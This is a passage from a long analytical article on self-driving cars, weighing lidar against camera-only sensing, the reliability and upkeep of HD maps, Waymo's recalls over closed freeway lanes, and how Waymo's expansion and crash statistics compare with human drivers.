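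The simplest conflict is over a measurement. Suppose the cameras put a car at 52 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre, and the lidar puts it at 50 metres, with a typical error of 5 centimetres. A standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its error:

distance = (52 × 1 + 50 × 400) / (1 + 400) = 50.005 metres

Neither sensor "wins" by decree. The more precise one counts 400 times as much.

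It is harder when one sensor reports an object and another reports nothing. Software can then ask how often each sensor makes that error in the present conditions. The odds that the object is real change by this factor:

(chance of a lidar report if it is real / if it is not) × (chance that the cameras find nothing if it is real / if it is not)

The table applies the formula to a case where the lidar reports an object and the cameras don't. The clear-daylight row again uses a miss rate and a ghost rate of 1 in 10,000 for each sensor. The other two rows use invented rates for bad conditions.

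| Conditions | Lidar factor | Camera factor | Change in the odds that the object is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 10,000 | 1/10,000 | None |
| Low sun, cameras miss half of objects | 10,000 | 1/2 | 5,000 times higher |
| Spray, lidar reports a ghost 1 time in 10 | 10 | 1/10,000 | 1,000 times lower |

So the answer to Musk's question depends on the conditions. The sensors are deadlocked only in the first row, where a radar reading or a few more frames can break the tie while the car slows down. In low sun, a camera-only car has no conflict to resolve because it has no other sensor that could show its cameras have missed something.

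In *Waymo's co-ceo presents on AI driving*, an investors' forum thread, one participant similarly noted that aircraft have long compared three sensors and used the reading that two agree on. The participant also asked what a Tesla does when two of its cameras have overlapping views and disagree. A car that uses only cameras can still get conflicting information, since its software has to reconcile different views and successive frames.

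A neural network that fuses sensors learns how much to rely on each one from examples rather than from a written table of error rates, so it can go wrong in conditions that its training data lacked. Possenti and colleagues found that public data sets concentrate on bad weather and contain few hardware and software faults, such as a laser losing power. They built 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data so that engineers can test for them. They also point out that fusion can hide a fault, because the merged result still looks fine and doesn't show which sensor is failing. A car therefore needs separate software to diagnose its sensors. Disagreement between sensors helps with this because it is often the first sign of a fault.

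On nuScenes, the method that combined cameras with lidar scored higher than those that used either one alone. If conflicts between the sensors did more harm than the extra data did good, the combined method should have scored lower. Most of the scenes were ordinary, though, so the scores are weak evidence about rare faults.

The part of Musk's objection that still holds is mostly about cost. One forum participant cited Karpathy's view that handling flat images and three-dimensional point clouds together complicates training and needs much more computing. This is a fair reason for a company to choose cameras, especially if it sells cars that a human supervises, but it doesn't show that lidar makes a car dangerous.

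Mobileye's shortcut doesn't work with early fusion. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that such a system can only be tested as a whole, because it has no separate channels whose failure rates could be multiplied. The same is true of Waymo's merged view, at least for errors made after the merge. Waymo has driven 220 million miles with no human driver, or about 7 million hours at Mobileye's assumed 30 miles an hour. That is enough for a rough comparison with the human rate of one fatal crash per million hours, but far too little to show a rate of one per billion.

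### Dolgov's ceiling

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone in a talk at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reported the talk in August. Dolgov accepted that cameras are a reasonable choice for matching human performance or building driver assistance, since people drive with just their eyes. But for a car that has to be much safer than a person, he said, "weak sensing just leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early."

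He described reliability in nines, such as 90 per cent, 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent. Each further nine takes about ten times the work of the one before. A demonstration may need one nine and driver assistance a few, while a car without a driver needs many more. The mistake is to pick the technology that improves fastest at first and assume that it will keep improving.

A hypothetical example shows how a curve like that flattens. Suppose that camera software makes a tenth as many errors for each tenfold increase in work, but that in 1 encounter in 100,000 the images don't contain the information the software needs. When the software's own errors are down to 10 per 100,000 encounters, the total is 11. Ten times more work brings it to 2, and ten times more again to 1.1, but no amount of work brings it below 1. If a lidar caught 99 per cent of the encounters that defeat the cameras, that minimum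 would fall to 1 in 10 million. This is the redundancy argument again, and it depends on the same unknown number.

Dolgov's examples were cases where cameras captured very little. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera picked up almost nothing, while the lidar showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In other cases, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. One Waymo car caught a tree branch that its wipers couldn't remove, and used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* also covered the dust storm and the nines.

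These examples show that a camera floor exists, but not how high it is. Dolgov chose them, and a collection of cases where lidar detected objects that weren't there would look quite different. The dust storm is also a hard case for Mobileye's vote, because if the radar had missed the pedestrian too, a majority of the sensors would have indicated a clear road.

Waymo repeated the argument later that month in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, whose first lesson is "Multimodal sensors are indispensable". The post says "the data is clear" but gives no figures for what happens without one of the three kinds of sensor.

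In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. "The AI can only make sense of what it sees," he said. Comparing them this way is the right kind of experiment, but Waymo gave no numbers. Axios concluded that Waymo's experience gave its argument weight but didn't settle the debate.

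### Tesla's answer and the missing data

Tesla had set out its position in January, when Ashok Elluswamy, its vice president of AI software, said, "The self-driving problem is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem," according to New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy’s 'need AI, not sensors' claim*. He said the cameras already captured enough information and the difficulty was extracting it. In his account of how the industry went wrong, reported by 32cars.ru (2026), large sets of sensors date from around 2008, when software could not interpret images well and engineers compensated with lidar and radar. He said the important task is to understand the scene and predict what other road users will do. Levandowski had made nearly the same argument eight years earlier.

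Elluswamy is right that camera images hold more information than software used to extract, as the rise in camera scores on nuScenes shows. Price (2026), in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*, reports that in October 2026 Musk used that phrase and promoted a Tesla robotaxi update for detecting animals in difficult conditions at night. If the update works, it is another example of better software finding something in the images that earlier software missed. If Waymo's cars do hit animals, lidar alone doesn't prevent it. But Musk's insult isn't evidence about sensors without the rates at which both fleets hit animals.

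His claim fails when the camera can't capture what is in front of it. No software can recover a pedestrian from an image that glare has completely washed out. Tesla could reply that the car should then slow down or stop, as a careful person would, so the camera's limits would restrict when the car can drive but not how safely it drives. That reply holds if the car can recognise that its view has failed, but NHTSA suspects that FSD does not do this reliably.

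Waymo could settle much of this from its own recordings. Offline software can find pedestrians that the car missed at first, because they usually become obvious as the car gets closer. In 10 million encounters, cameras that missed 1 pedestrian in 10,000 would miss 1,000. If the lidar also missed 10 of those, the 1 per cent in the example would be about right. If it missed 500, a second sensor would help far less than Waymo implies. Waymo could also use the recordings to test Musk's claim, by counting the conflicts in which the fused system chose worse than the cameras alone would have.

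Publishing the experiment that Thirumalai described, with results broken down by glare, fog, dust and darkness, would also help. The experiment would need a system designed to use only cameras, since a model designed around three sensors may do unusually badly when it loses one.

Comparing the two fleets on the road will take longer. They differ in their maps, software and service areas as well as their sensors, and Electrek put Tesla's total at only 380,000 driverless miles in August 2026. Even with no crashes, that distance could rule out only crash rates above about one in 127,000 miles, at 95 per cent confidence. Human drivers have one fatal accident per 30 million miles, based on Mobileye's figure.

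## Do HD maps go out of date, and can a car drive without one?

An HD map can contradict a car's sensors, just as two sensors can contradict each other. This usually happens because the road has changed since it was surveyed. Road crews repaint lanes, close ramps and add crossings every day.

Critics of HD maps argue that a car that trusts an old map may do worse than a car with no map, because it won't slow down as it follows a lane that no longer exists. Keeping the map current means surveying every road repeatedly, which they say a company can afford in a few busy cities but not across a continent. On this view, better software can't solve the problem, because a car that depends on a map can only go where somebody has recently paid for a survey. Levandowski cited a red light in San Francisco as evidence that a faulty map endangers people.

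### The red light in San Francisco

Uber launched its self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on 14 December 2016, with staff at the wheel. That morning a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of the cars driving through a red light near the Museum of Modern Art. According to Inverse's *Video Shows a Self-Driving Uber Running a Red Light*, a group of cars hurried through on yellow, the last entering as the light changed, and the Uber followed about three seconds later.

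Uber blamed "human error" and suspended the driver. It told Inverse that the car was not driving itself, carried no customers and was not part of the pilot. *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco* (Worland, 2016) reported the company's explanation that the driver was at fault.

In February 2017, the *New York Times* contradicted this account, citing two anonymous employees and internal Uber documents. Gruber (2017), a technology blogger, quotes its report that the car "was, in fact, driving itself" and that Uber's mapping programs had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the San Francisco area. The Drive adds that reports required by California would have shown whether a person or the software was in control. Uber moved its cars to Arizona instead of complying.

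Levandowski ran Uber's self-driving work at the time. He told Electrek in 2019 that a crossing "just wasn't in the map, which is why the car drove through that". Both he and the *Times* said that the car was driving itself and that its mapping was at fault, which contradicts most of Uber's original account. They differ on whether the map lacked a crossing or a traffic light, though both could be true if the crossing had its own signal. Levandowski was in a position to know, but by 2019 he was also selling a product that used no HD map.

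The incident is good evidence that a faulty map can endanger people, but weaker evidence that maps go out of date, because nobody has shown that the crossing was new. The map makers may have overlooked it when they first made the map.

The light was also in plain view. Self-driving cars commonly use the map to tell the camera software where to look for each signal, which prevents it from mistaking a brake light or a shop sign for a red light. If Uber's cars did this, the software may never have looked for a signal that the map left out. A car that also searches for unmapped signals could still have detected the light and stopped.

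### Making a map and paying for it

Making an HD map starts with a survey drive. Software lines up the lidar scans from several passes along each street, because a position error of a few centimetres would otherwise make the same kerb appear twice. It removes things that appear in one pass but not another, such as parked cars. It then proposes lanes, stop lines and signals, and works out which signal governs which lane.

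People usually check the map. Templeton (2018), in *Driving without a map is another example of being cheap*, explained that most teams wanted human reviewers because AI could not yet fully understand a road by itself. Some checks are easy to automate, such as confirming that every lane leads somewhere and that every signal controls at least one lane, but neither of these would catch a signal missing from the map.

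Self-driving companies seldom publish their mapping costs. Chinese industry reports in the early 2020s widely repeated estimates of about 1,000 yuan per kilometre (roughly $230 a mile) for a map accurate to centimetres, and about 10 yuan per kilometre ($2.30 a mile) for one accurate to tenths of a metre. These figures are only a rough guide, because they circulated without a detailed breakdown and American wages are higher.

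Even so, they help separate two versions of the cost objection. Surveying a city with 1,000 miles of streets once would cost $230,000. If 100 taxis each drove 50,000 miles a year there, the survey would add 4.6 cents to each mile in the first year. A human driver costs $1.33 a mile, so a robotaxi company can afford a good map of a busy city.

The United States has about 4 million miles of public road. Surveying it all once at the same rate would cost around $920 million, and repeating the survey every three months would cost $3.7 billion a year. Most of those roads carry so little traffic that a taxi company would never earn back the cost of mapping them. Templeton accepted that some roads would be uneconomical to map, but argued that demand on them is low by definition, and that people who want to use one would be willing to drive it manually once to record it. That solution suits someone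 who lives on a remote road better than a carmaker that promises customers a car that can drive itself on any road.

Companies have also duplicated each other's work. The head of Level 5, Lyft's self-driving unit, told In Practise that businesses such as HERE and DeepMap were trying to sell HD maps to the whole industry, but that the lack of a common format still made the field "the Wild West".

### Noticing that the road has changed

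A fleet can reduce the cost of updates by using its taxis as survey vehicles, provided the cars can detect where the map is wrong. If the lidar scan a car uses to locate itself fits the stored surface everywhere except along one kerb, the kerb has probably moved. Software can also project the map's lane lines into the camera image and check whether there is paint beneath them. A steady stream of cars crossing a stored lane boundary also suggests that the boundary has gone.

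A car with an HD map can detect a missing feature more easily than a new one. If the map records a stop sign, the car can check that exact spot to see whether the sign is still there. It has to find a new stop sign without the map's help, as a car with no map would.

False alarms are the main difficulty, because most of the road has not changed on any given day. Suppose 1 crossing in 1,000 has changed since the last survey. The car's software detects 90 per cent of real changes and wrongly reports a change at 1 per cent of unchanged crossings. Each report multiplies the odds of a real change by 0.90 / 0.01, or 90.

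| Cars reporting a change, with none disagreeing | Chance that the crossing has really changed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 | 8 per cent |
| 2 | 89 per cent |
| 3 | 99.9 per cent |

The first report that the map is out of date is probably wrong, but three together are almost certainly right if the cars make independent mistakes. Cars that pass on the same wet evening may all misread the same reflection. Waiting for reports from different times of day gives a fleet better evidence, but the map stays wrong for longer.

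The first car to arrive can't wait for the others, but often it doesn't need to, because it can act on whichever source calls for more caution. The car should stop if the camera detects a stop sign that isn't on the map, and usually also if the map has a stop sign that the camera doesn't detect. This rule fails when both options carry some danger. For example, a car that meets cones on a fast road may have to choose between braking in front of a lorry and changing lanes.

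In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) released the first public data set for testing whether software can detect changes missing from a map. They searched thousands of hours of recordings from self-driving cars in six North American cities and published about 1,000 short recordings, of which about 200 show a real change, such as a new crossing or repainted lanes. That was too few to train on, so they made artificial examples by editing the maps. For instance, deleting a crossing from the map makes an unchanged street look like one with a new crossing. Models trained on these edited maps also recognised some real changes.

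Artificial edits imitate roadworks poorly, though, because real roadworks may move several lanes, a stop line and a kerb together. *ArgoTweak* (2025) addressed this with a data set that pairs realistic outdated maps with current maps and sensor data from the same place. It breaks each large change into small edits to individual lines, so that software can correct one part of the map and leave the rest alone. Models trained on it handled real changes better than models trained on artificial edits.

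The effort Lambert and Hays needed to find their examples suggests that permanent changes to lanes and crossings are rare on any one stretch of road, which undermines Levandowski's claim that nobody can map fast enough. But a large fleet covers so many streets that it will encounter them regularly. Temporary changes are far more common. A crew can close a lane at ten at night and reopen it at five in the morning, before three cars have confirmed the closure.

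### Why keep a map that is sometimes wrong?

In August 2026, Waymo described HD maps as a "prior", a statistical term for a belief held before seeing new evidence. The company said its cars treat the map as another input, like a sensor, that acts as a "mental memory". The map helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and frees the onboard computer to focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo said an AI-driven system updates the maps continuously, but gave no figure for how long a change takes to reach the cars.

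Lyft's head of self-driving made the same point about computing. A car has to replan 10 to 20 times a second, and working out the lanes and stop signs again each time takes computing power away from tracking people and vehicles. This argument is weaker now than it was around 2020 because cars carry faster computers.

A map also extends beyond what the car can see. Braking distance, leaving out reaction time, is

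distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A car going 30 metres a second (67 miles an hour) needs 150 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared. If a sharp bend or a set of traffic lights lies just over the brow of a hill, the car's sensors may detect it only from 80 metres. With a map, the car can slow down before it reaches the top. Without one, it would have to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, which a passenger would find alarming and a driver close behind might not expect. The map does not help with a queue of stopped cars over the same hill, but the car can always drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

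Templeton defended maps for a different reason, seven months before Levandowski's post, in reply to Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers who had built a car that drove without a detailed map. He thought engineers were trying to save money too early. He wrote that every self-driving team will one day present its safety case to a board of directors, which will decide whether to release the car, and that until then being safe sooner is worth "almost any amount of money". One of the MIT researchers had objected that the map of even a small city takes up gigabytes, and Templeton replied that a car can easily store that much and download any unfamiliar street as it approaches.

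His argument is sound for a company that wants to launch a taxi service first and cut costs later. He accepted that the reasoning is different for cars sold to the public, where an extra $5,000 in parts can add $10,000 or more to the price. His argument also isn't an answer to Levandowski, who had given up on removing the driver in the near future and so had no board decision to rush for.

Templeton went further and argued that a car is more capable with even an old, wrong map than with none, because the map's errors are obvious. The red light in San Francisco is a counterexample if the map caused the software not to look where the light was. His claim holds for cars that check the map against live sensor data and use the sensor data when the two disagree.

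People can also inspect a stored map before anyone rides in the car, which they can't do with lanes that software draws moments before using them. This makes the map a quick way to pass human knowledge to a whole fleet. After Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads in spring 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and updated the vehicles' maps as an interim remedy. According to NHTSA (2026), every affected vehicle had the update by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

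### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The stored map would normally show such a lane as open, so the cars would have needed live sensing to overrule the map.

| Dates in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on six occasions |
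| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed |

A passenger in one of the May incidents posted a video and wrote that the car "blasted through cones, swerved huge trucks and sped away from the cops". SFist (2026) reported that a second video showed a remote operator taking over before the episode began. Waymo replied that its cars safely pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

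Waymo stopped driving on freeways the day after the May incidents and later recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on them without a human driver. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the software might fail to recognise the construction zone (a perception fault), give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning fault), or both. Waymo did not say how many of the seven cars each explanation applied to, and it left the form's cause field blank. It did say that in the Phoenix incidents the cars did not recognise the closure signs on the ramps.

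Waymo did not blame the map, and its fix also suggests the problem was mostly in perception and planning. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. But Waymo also made operational changes to "better identify" planned construction zones and prevent cars from entering them. Those closures were scheduled, but the information did not reach the cars in a form that kept them away. In that sense the cars' stored knowledge was out of date, even though the lane lines in the map were probably correct. The main fault was that the cars' sensing did not correct this outdated knowledge.

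All the cars had the new software by 29 June, and according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026), public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July. But new incidents began in October. Wilkins reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) that Waymo issued another update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", and that the three cars drove into a closure three days later.

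California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, lists two reasons. Three cars had entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, which may or may not be the same event as the one dated 9 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the department told reporters that "recurring incursions" had continued despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every city, except for tests with people behind the wheel.

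*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, which cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy yet. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand, whose gestures even an up-to-date map cannot record. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something briefly blocked the officer from view.

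There were no injuries or collisions in the October and November lane closures. Based on Waymo's figure of 10,000 construction zones a day, its cars failed in about 13 of 380,000 zones in the spring, or 1 in 29,000. That rate is too low for freeways, because all the failures happened there while most of the zones were presumably on city streets. The freeway rate could be many times higher, but Waymo has not published how many freeway zones its cars passed. Incidents were about as frequent in the autumn (11 in 40 days) as in the spring (13 in 38 days), although Waymo may have been driving more freeway miles by then.

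These failures are awkward for Waymo's account of its maps, which depends on the car detecting what is new. But they don't show that a car without an HD map would have done better. It would still have had to recognise the cones, and an ordinary navigation map would have sent it down the same ramp. Lidar easily detects a cone at moderate distances, so the problem was not imprecise sensing either. Waymo's software needed to treat everything behind a row of cones as closed, and its failure to do so is closer to the weakness in software that Levandowski described.

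### Maps made by other people's cars

Mobileye avoids most of the survey cost by collecting map data from cars that customers already drive. Its driver-assistance cameras recognise lane markings, signs and poles, as well as the paths drivers take. Each car sends back a description of about 10 kilobytes per kilometre instead of video. Mobileye's servers combine data from many drives into one map, which averages out the errors of individual cars.

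Lyft's head of self-driving found the method interesting, but said it works only because Mobileye's system is in so many cars. How current the map is therefore depends on traffic. If 1 car in 50 sends data, a street with 5,000 cars a day gets 100 reports a day, and a new crossing could be on the map by the evening. A lane with 10 cars a day gets one report every five days, so collecting the three reports in the earlier example would take about two weeks. Quiet roads tend to change less often, so the delay matters less there.

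Templeton's criticism of Mobileye was different. He thought the company was wrong to design its map around scarce bandwidth, because data links keep getting cheaper and a smaller map usually means losing some capability. Mobileye's map, for example, leaves out the dense surface that a lidar can match its scans against. It is still unclear whether a driverless car needs that surface, but a lighter map seems to be enough for supervised driving, and it costs far less to keep up to date.

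### Drawing the map while driving

Online mapping removes the need for stored lane geometry. *HDMapNet* (2021), one of the papers that established the method, converts images from cameras around the car, lidar points or both into a view from above. A neural network labels each small square of that view as lane divider, road edge, crossing or none of these. The system then joins the labelled squares into lines, which planning software can use more easily than a grid.

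*MapTR* (2022) skipped the joining step. Its network outputs each line directly as a list of points, which is faster, but the same points can be listed in many correct orders. A lane divider can run from front to back or back to front, and the outline of a crossing can start at any corner. If training accepted only one order, the network would be penalised for correct answers. MapTR instead scores the network against whichever equivalent order is closest to its output. Its smallest version ran at 25 frames a second on a desktop graphics card.

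Researchers usually score online maps by Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point on the predicted line to the nearest point on the true line, calculated in both directions. A line normally counts as correct if the result is below a limit, and the benchmark averages the scores for limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. An error of half a metre is tolerable for a supervised car in a lane 3.5 metres wide, but it is ten times the cell size of HD maps that use a five-centimetre grid.

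The usual test also covers only 30 metres ahead of the car. At 15 metres a second (34 miles an hour), the car covers that distance in two seconds and needs 37.5 metres to stop comfortably. A stored map is not limited to that range, so the systems being tested do not yet do everything a stored map does.

Scores from these tests were also too high for several years. *Localization is All You Evaluate* (Lilja and colleagues, 2024) found that more than 80 per cent of the test samples in nuScenes lay within 5 metres of a place in the training data. The networks could partly remember the streets instead of working out the lanes from the camera images. When the researchers retrained the methods and tested them on places outside the training data, some lost more than 45 points out of 100. A method that works only on streets it has already seen relies on a kind of stored map that nobody can inspect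 or correct.

Waymo has adopted online mapping as well. The large model it described in 2025 produces an HD map as one of its outputs, so the car can compare the lanes it has just worked out with the stored ones. Stored and live maps are now less of an either-or choice than they were in 2018, because a company can use both and rely less on the stored map as the live one improves.

### Carmakers that dropped HD maps

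Chinese carmakers provide the largest practical test of driving without HD maps. In September 2022, Xpeng launched a system for city streets in Guangzhou that relied on HD maps. Expanding city by city was slow, partly because Chinese law allows only licensed companies to survey for such maps and requires official approval before publication. In 2023, Huawei introduced a version of its driver assistance that did not need HD maps, and Xpeng moved in the same direction. Li Auto began sending a mapless system to about 240,000 cars across China in July 2024.

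These systems draw the lanes from live sensor data, but they still use ordinary navigation maps, sometimes with extra detail such as the number of lanes at a junction. Within about two years, city driver assistance in China went from a few mapped cities to most of the country. This strongly supports Levandowski's claim that HD maps limit scale, at least for the kind of product he proposed to build.

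Most of the cars that stopped using HD maps still had lidar. Huawei's, Li Auto's and Xpeng's mapless systems of 2023 and early 2024 used it to find kerbs, barriers and other obstacles without a stored map. These carmakers had given up one of the two technologies Levandowski called crutches, and for a time they relied more on the other. Xpeng began to drop lidar only in late 2024.

All of these systems were Level 2, so the driver was supposed to correct the software when it misread a junction. The spread of mapless driving therefore does not show how often such a car would go wrong by itself. A driver may be content with a system that needs correcting once in 100 miles, but a driverless taxi that failed as often would need rescuing several times a week, with no driver in the car to take over.

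## What did the geofenced route with lidar and HD maps deliver?

Waymo removed the human driver while keeping lidar, HD maps and a geofence. In 2018, Levandowski expected this approach to scale badly and thought true Level 4 cars were many years away. Waymo took about five years to get beyond a small service and has grown quickly since.

### From one suburb to 15 cities

Waymo opened its taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix on 5 December 2018, thirteen days before Levandowski's post. It served a few hundred people, with an employee behind the wheel. Small groups of passengers began riding with nobody in the front seats in 2019. In October 2020, 22 months after the post, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public across about 50 square miles of those suburbs. This was a Level 4 taxi service, though only in a place with wide streets and little rain.

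He was closer to right about scale. Waymo (2023) announced its first million rider-only miles in February 2023, more than four years after the Phoenix launch. The fleet now drives that far about every two days.

Waymo follows similar steps in each new city. Staff drive the streets to map them, and then the cars drive themselves with a specialist at the wheel. Employees take the first rides without a specialist, followed by invited members of the public and finally anyone with the app. Waymo was about to begin the first two steps in Munich in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The last two steps have become much faster.

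| City | First driverless rides for the public | Open to everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | 2019 | October 2020 | About a year |
| San Francisco | Late 2022 | June 2024 | About a year and a half |
| Los Angeles | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| Dallas and Houston | February 2026 | August 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | September 2026 | October 2026 | 6 weeks |

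The gap partly reflects factors other than the technology. In San Francisco, Waymo also had to wait for state permits, which city officials opposed, and a waiting list in any city depends partly on how many cars the company has. The earlier steps also take longer than the table suggests. Waymo announced Tampa in November 2025, and in early July 2026 it was still preparing to take the specialists out of its cars there and in San Diego, Denver and Las Vegas. It opened Tampa, San Diego and Denver to the public on 1 September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

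Las Vegas brought the number of cities Waymo serves to 15. In late October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas it already served, or five times the area of its Tampa service. It expects to expand more slowly abroad and hopes to carry its first passengers in Toronto in 2028.

### Miles, cars and rides

| Date | Rider-only miles so far |
|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million |
| June 2024 | 22 million |
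| September 2025 | 127 million |
| December 2025 | 170 million |
| March 2026 | 221 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million |

The September 2025 figure comes from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's total for June 2026 is the sum of five areas: Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). It leaves out the cities that opened in 2026, so the true total is higher and the table understates recent growth. Quarterly mileage in the five older areas looks flat, at about 50 million in each of the first two quarters of 2026, but the second quarter included the first freeway suspension.

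Waymo's fleet grew from 3,067 cars in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, going by the numbers in its recalls. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. To reach that, it would have had to add more cars in the last six weeks of the year than in the previous eleven months.

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024, according to Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025). In the same post, the company said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026.

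Waymo's national ridership is probably well short of that. The best recent figures come from filings with California's utilities regulator, analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo completed a record 1.53 million driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50 per cent more than a year earlier but only 8 per cent above the best week of April. Rides had dropped over the summer while the cars were off the freeways. California had at least 2,100 of the fleet's 3,800 or more cars, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). If cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000 rides a week, but cars in newer cities are probably less busy. Herger's own estimate of 4 million rides a month starts from 1.4 million in the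 Bay Area alone, which is hard to reconcile with 1.53 million for the whole state.

Bloomberg's breakdown also lists service areas of 350 square miles in Phoenix, more than 330 in the Bay Area, and 50 or 60 in most of the 2026 cities. With Las Vegas and the October additions, the total is roughly 1,900 square miles, about the land area of Delaware.

If Levandowski's post meant that a company could not repeat the Phoenix service elsewhere at a reasonable speed, it was wrong, because Waymo opened more cities in 2026 than in all its previous years. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 4 million miles a week are roughly one in 15,000 of those. Waymo is still unavailable in most of the country. In August, California allowed it to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up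 robotaxi service across California*). Hubbard points out that the filings now cover 18 counties instead of five, but that Waymo's rides could still be concentrated in a few places.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Growing this fast doesn't show that a taxi service is safe. Waymo publishes a safety comparison with human drivers every quarter, and the result depends a good deal on the company's counting method.

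Waymo uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from every operator of automated vehicles to count its own cars' crashes. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Because crash rates are higher in dense districts, it gives more weight to human crashes in the places where its cars drive most.

The count includes crashes in which anyone was hurt, whichever vehicle they were in and whoever was at fault. If a driver runs into the back of a Waymo at a red light and someone is hurt, the crash counts against Waymo. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data don't include such vehicles either.

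The unit is crashed vehicles per mile, which is easy to confuse with crashes per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then crashes with somebody outside its fleet also has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles, the same rate as the two people. Comparing its rate with one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as bad.

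Waymo (2026) reported that, over 220 million miles through March 2026, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo's announcement that the fleet was now driving enough miles for direct comparisons, and that consistent results across cities strengthened the conclusions.

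The update through June 2026 covers 271.3 million miles. Waymo gives each reduction as both a percentage and a number of crashes, so readers can calculate the counts.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Luck could have lowered the count of three crashes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying count runs up to about nine, which would still be an 84 per cent reduction. The headline result is therefore solid for the fleet as a whole but is weak evidence about single cities. In Atlanta, for example, Waymo had no serious crashes by March, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average. But average human drivers would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

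The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can do little about a driver who runs into it from behind. If conflicts between lidar and cameras often made the cars brake for nothing, as Musk's argument about sensor contention implies, the resulting crashes would also be front-to-rear. Waymo's front-to-rear rate is about half the human one, so such braking can't be causing many injuries.

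### Objections to the comparison

Some safety advocates call the data incomplete, the transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reported when the total was 170 million miles. Waymo has answered some versions of this complaint better than others.

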